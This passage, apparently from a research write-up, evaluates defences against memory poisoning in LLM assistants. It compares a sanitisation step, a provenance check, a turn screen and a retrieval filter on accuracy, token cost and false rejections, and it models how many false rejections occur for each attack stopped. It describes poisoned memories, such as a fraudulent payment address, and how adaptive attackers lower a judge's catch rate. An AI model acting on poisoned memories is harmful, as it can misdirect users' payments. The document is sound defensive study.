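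The same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and made the defences' decisions. Token overhead is the number of tokens the defence itself used, as a share of the number the undefended assistant used.

| Defence | Change in accuracy, points | Token overhead | Decisions that rejected something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0% |
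| Turn screen | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval filter | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| The stack | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. Bhowmik also declines to treat the gains of 4.7 points as real benefits. The turn screen blocked only three different turns, and blocking a turn changes which memories Mem0 extracts afterwards. That kind of variation can be large. Accuracy on one conversation differed from the undefended runs by 9 points under the provenance check, even though the check blocked nothing.

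An earlier version of the study reported that the retrieval filter lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but a different model answered the questions whenever the filter was on. When Bhowmik ran that model without the filter, accuracy still fell by 2.9 points, so the change of model explained about two-thirds of the apparent drop. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from zero. A developer who takes the judge from one company and the assistant from another can avoid this confusion by using the same answering model with and without the filter.

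Much of what the retrieval filter did also didn't show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, often the same memory several times. An annotator who didn't know how the answers had turned out reviewed 50 of these decisions, and Bhowmik settled four unclear ones. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the memory's content. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, but only three of those turned a right answer into a wrong one, since the assistant usually had other memories to draw on.

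A vetting judge, like the turn screen, decides before a memory is stored. But if it reads only the candidate memory, its evidence is closer to the retrieval filter's: a short extracted sentence without the conversation around it. Bhowmik suggests that this missing context is why the filter distrusted so many harmless memories. A mistaken rejection by a vetting judge would also last longer than one by the filter, because the memory would be missing from every later conversation.

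A simple judge should use a modest number of extra tokens. Mem0 stored about one and a half memories per turn in the undefended runs, so a judge would make at least that many calls for each call the turn screen makes. AM-Sentry's checklist and second judge would use more tokens, since each candidate needs a longer prompt and often two calls.

These results don't show how much a rule about sources would interfere with ordinary use. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, and the software treated every turn as the user's, so the provenance check had nothing to block. In an office, where many true facts arrive in email from outsiders, the same check would fire constantly. AM-Sentry's utility test is closer to office work, but its results don't include how often the judge rejected a genuine change from an outsider.

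Other filters have harmed ordinary use much more. When Gao and colleagues rejected candidates for high perplexity alone, the agents' accuracy without an attack fell from 94.40% to 61.28%. The attack success rate fell only from 62.55% to 58.64%, because a language model can predict a fluent lie more easily than ordinary technical notes full of web addresses and settings. Bhowmik cites a similar case from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

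A developer also has to decide what happens when a call to the judge fails. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a failed call as approval, so a server error could let a memory through unchecked. The later code stops the whole run, which suits an experiment better than an office assistant. Holding the candidate memory until the judge is available again would avoid both problems but would delay saving the memory.

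### False rejections when attacks are rare

Suppose that a company's assistants propose a million candidate memories, of which 100 are malicious. A judge catches 85% of the malicious ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. The number of attacks is invented, but the other two figures are close to what AM-Sentry's strictest policy achieved on fixed attacks and to how often Bhowmik's retrieval filter rejected harmless memories. The judge stops 85 attacks and makes

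$$0.02 \times 999{,}900 = 19{,}998$$

false rejections. Only about one rejection in 236 is an attack, and 15 attacks still get through.

The false rejection rate affects this ratio far more than the catch rate. The next table keeps the catch rate at 85% and changes only how often the judge rejects harmless candidates. The lowest rate is the turn screen's, and the highest is the one Gao and colleagues aimed for when they set their thresholds.

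| Harmless candidates rejected | False rejections per million candidates | False rejections per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about 4,000 | 47 |
| 2% | about 20,000 | 235 |
| 15% | about 150,000 | 1,765 |

Adaptive attackers increase the number of false rejections for each attack stopped. If the catch rate fell to 35%, roughly the share of attacks that the optimised instructions blocked on Kimi after attackers adapted, the judge would still make about 20,000 false rejections but stop only 35 attacks, or one for about every 571 false rejections.

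The judge can still be worth having. At a 2% rate, an assistant that proposes ten memories a day would lose a true one about every five days, and the user would usually have to repeat something as a result. A single invoice sent to a fraudster could easily do more harm than 235 repeated remarks. For a memory about someone's taste in restaurants, the judge probably causes more trouble than it prevents.

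Sending rejected memories to a person for review would recover the true ones, but at a minute each, reviewers would spend about 335 hours confirming 85 attacks. After a few hundred harmless memories in a row, they might also start approving everything, including the false address.

The judge makes fewer false rejections for each attack it stops if it handles only the candidates that could do serious harm. Suppose software picks out the 10,000 candidates in which an outside source changes a contact or payment detail, and all 100 attacks are among them. With the same error rates, the judge stops 85 attacks and wrongly rejects 198 genuine changes. The 2% false rejection rate is too optimistic for this group, because a real change of address looks much like a fraudulent one. Even at 20%, the judge would make 1,980 false rejections, or about 23 for each attack stopped, and asking the bookkeeper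 to confirm each of those changes with the client would be a normal precaution.
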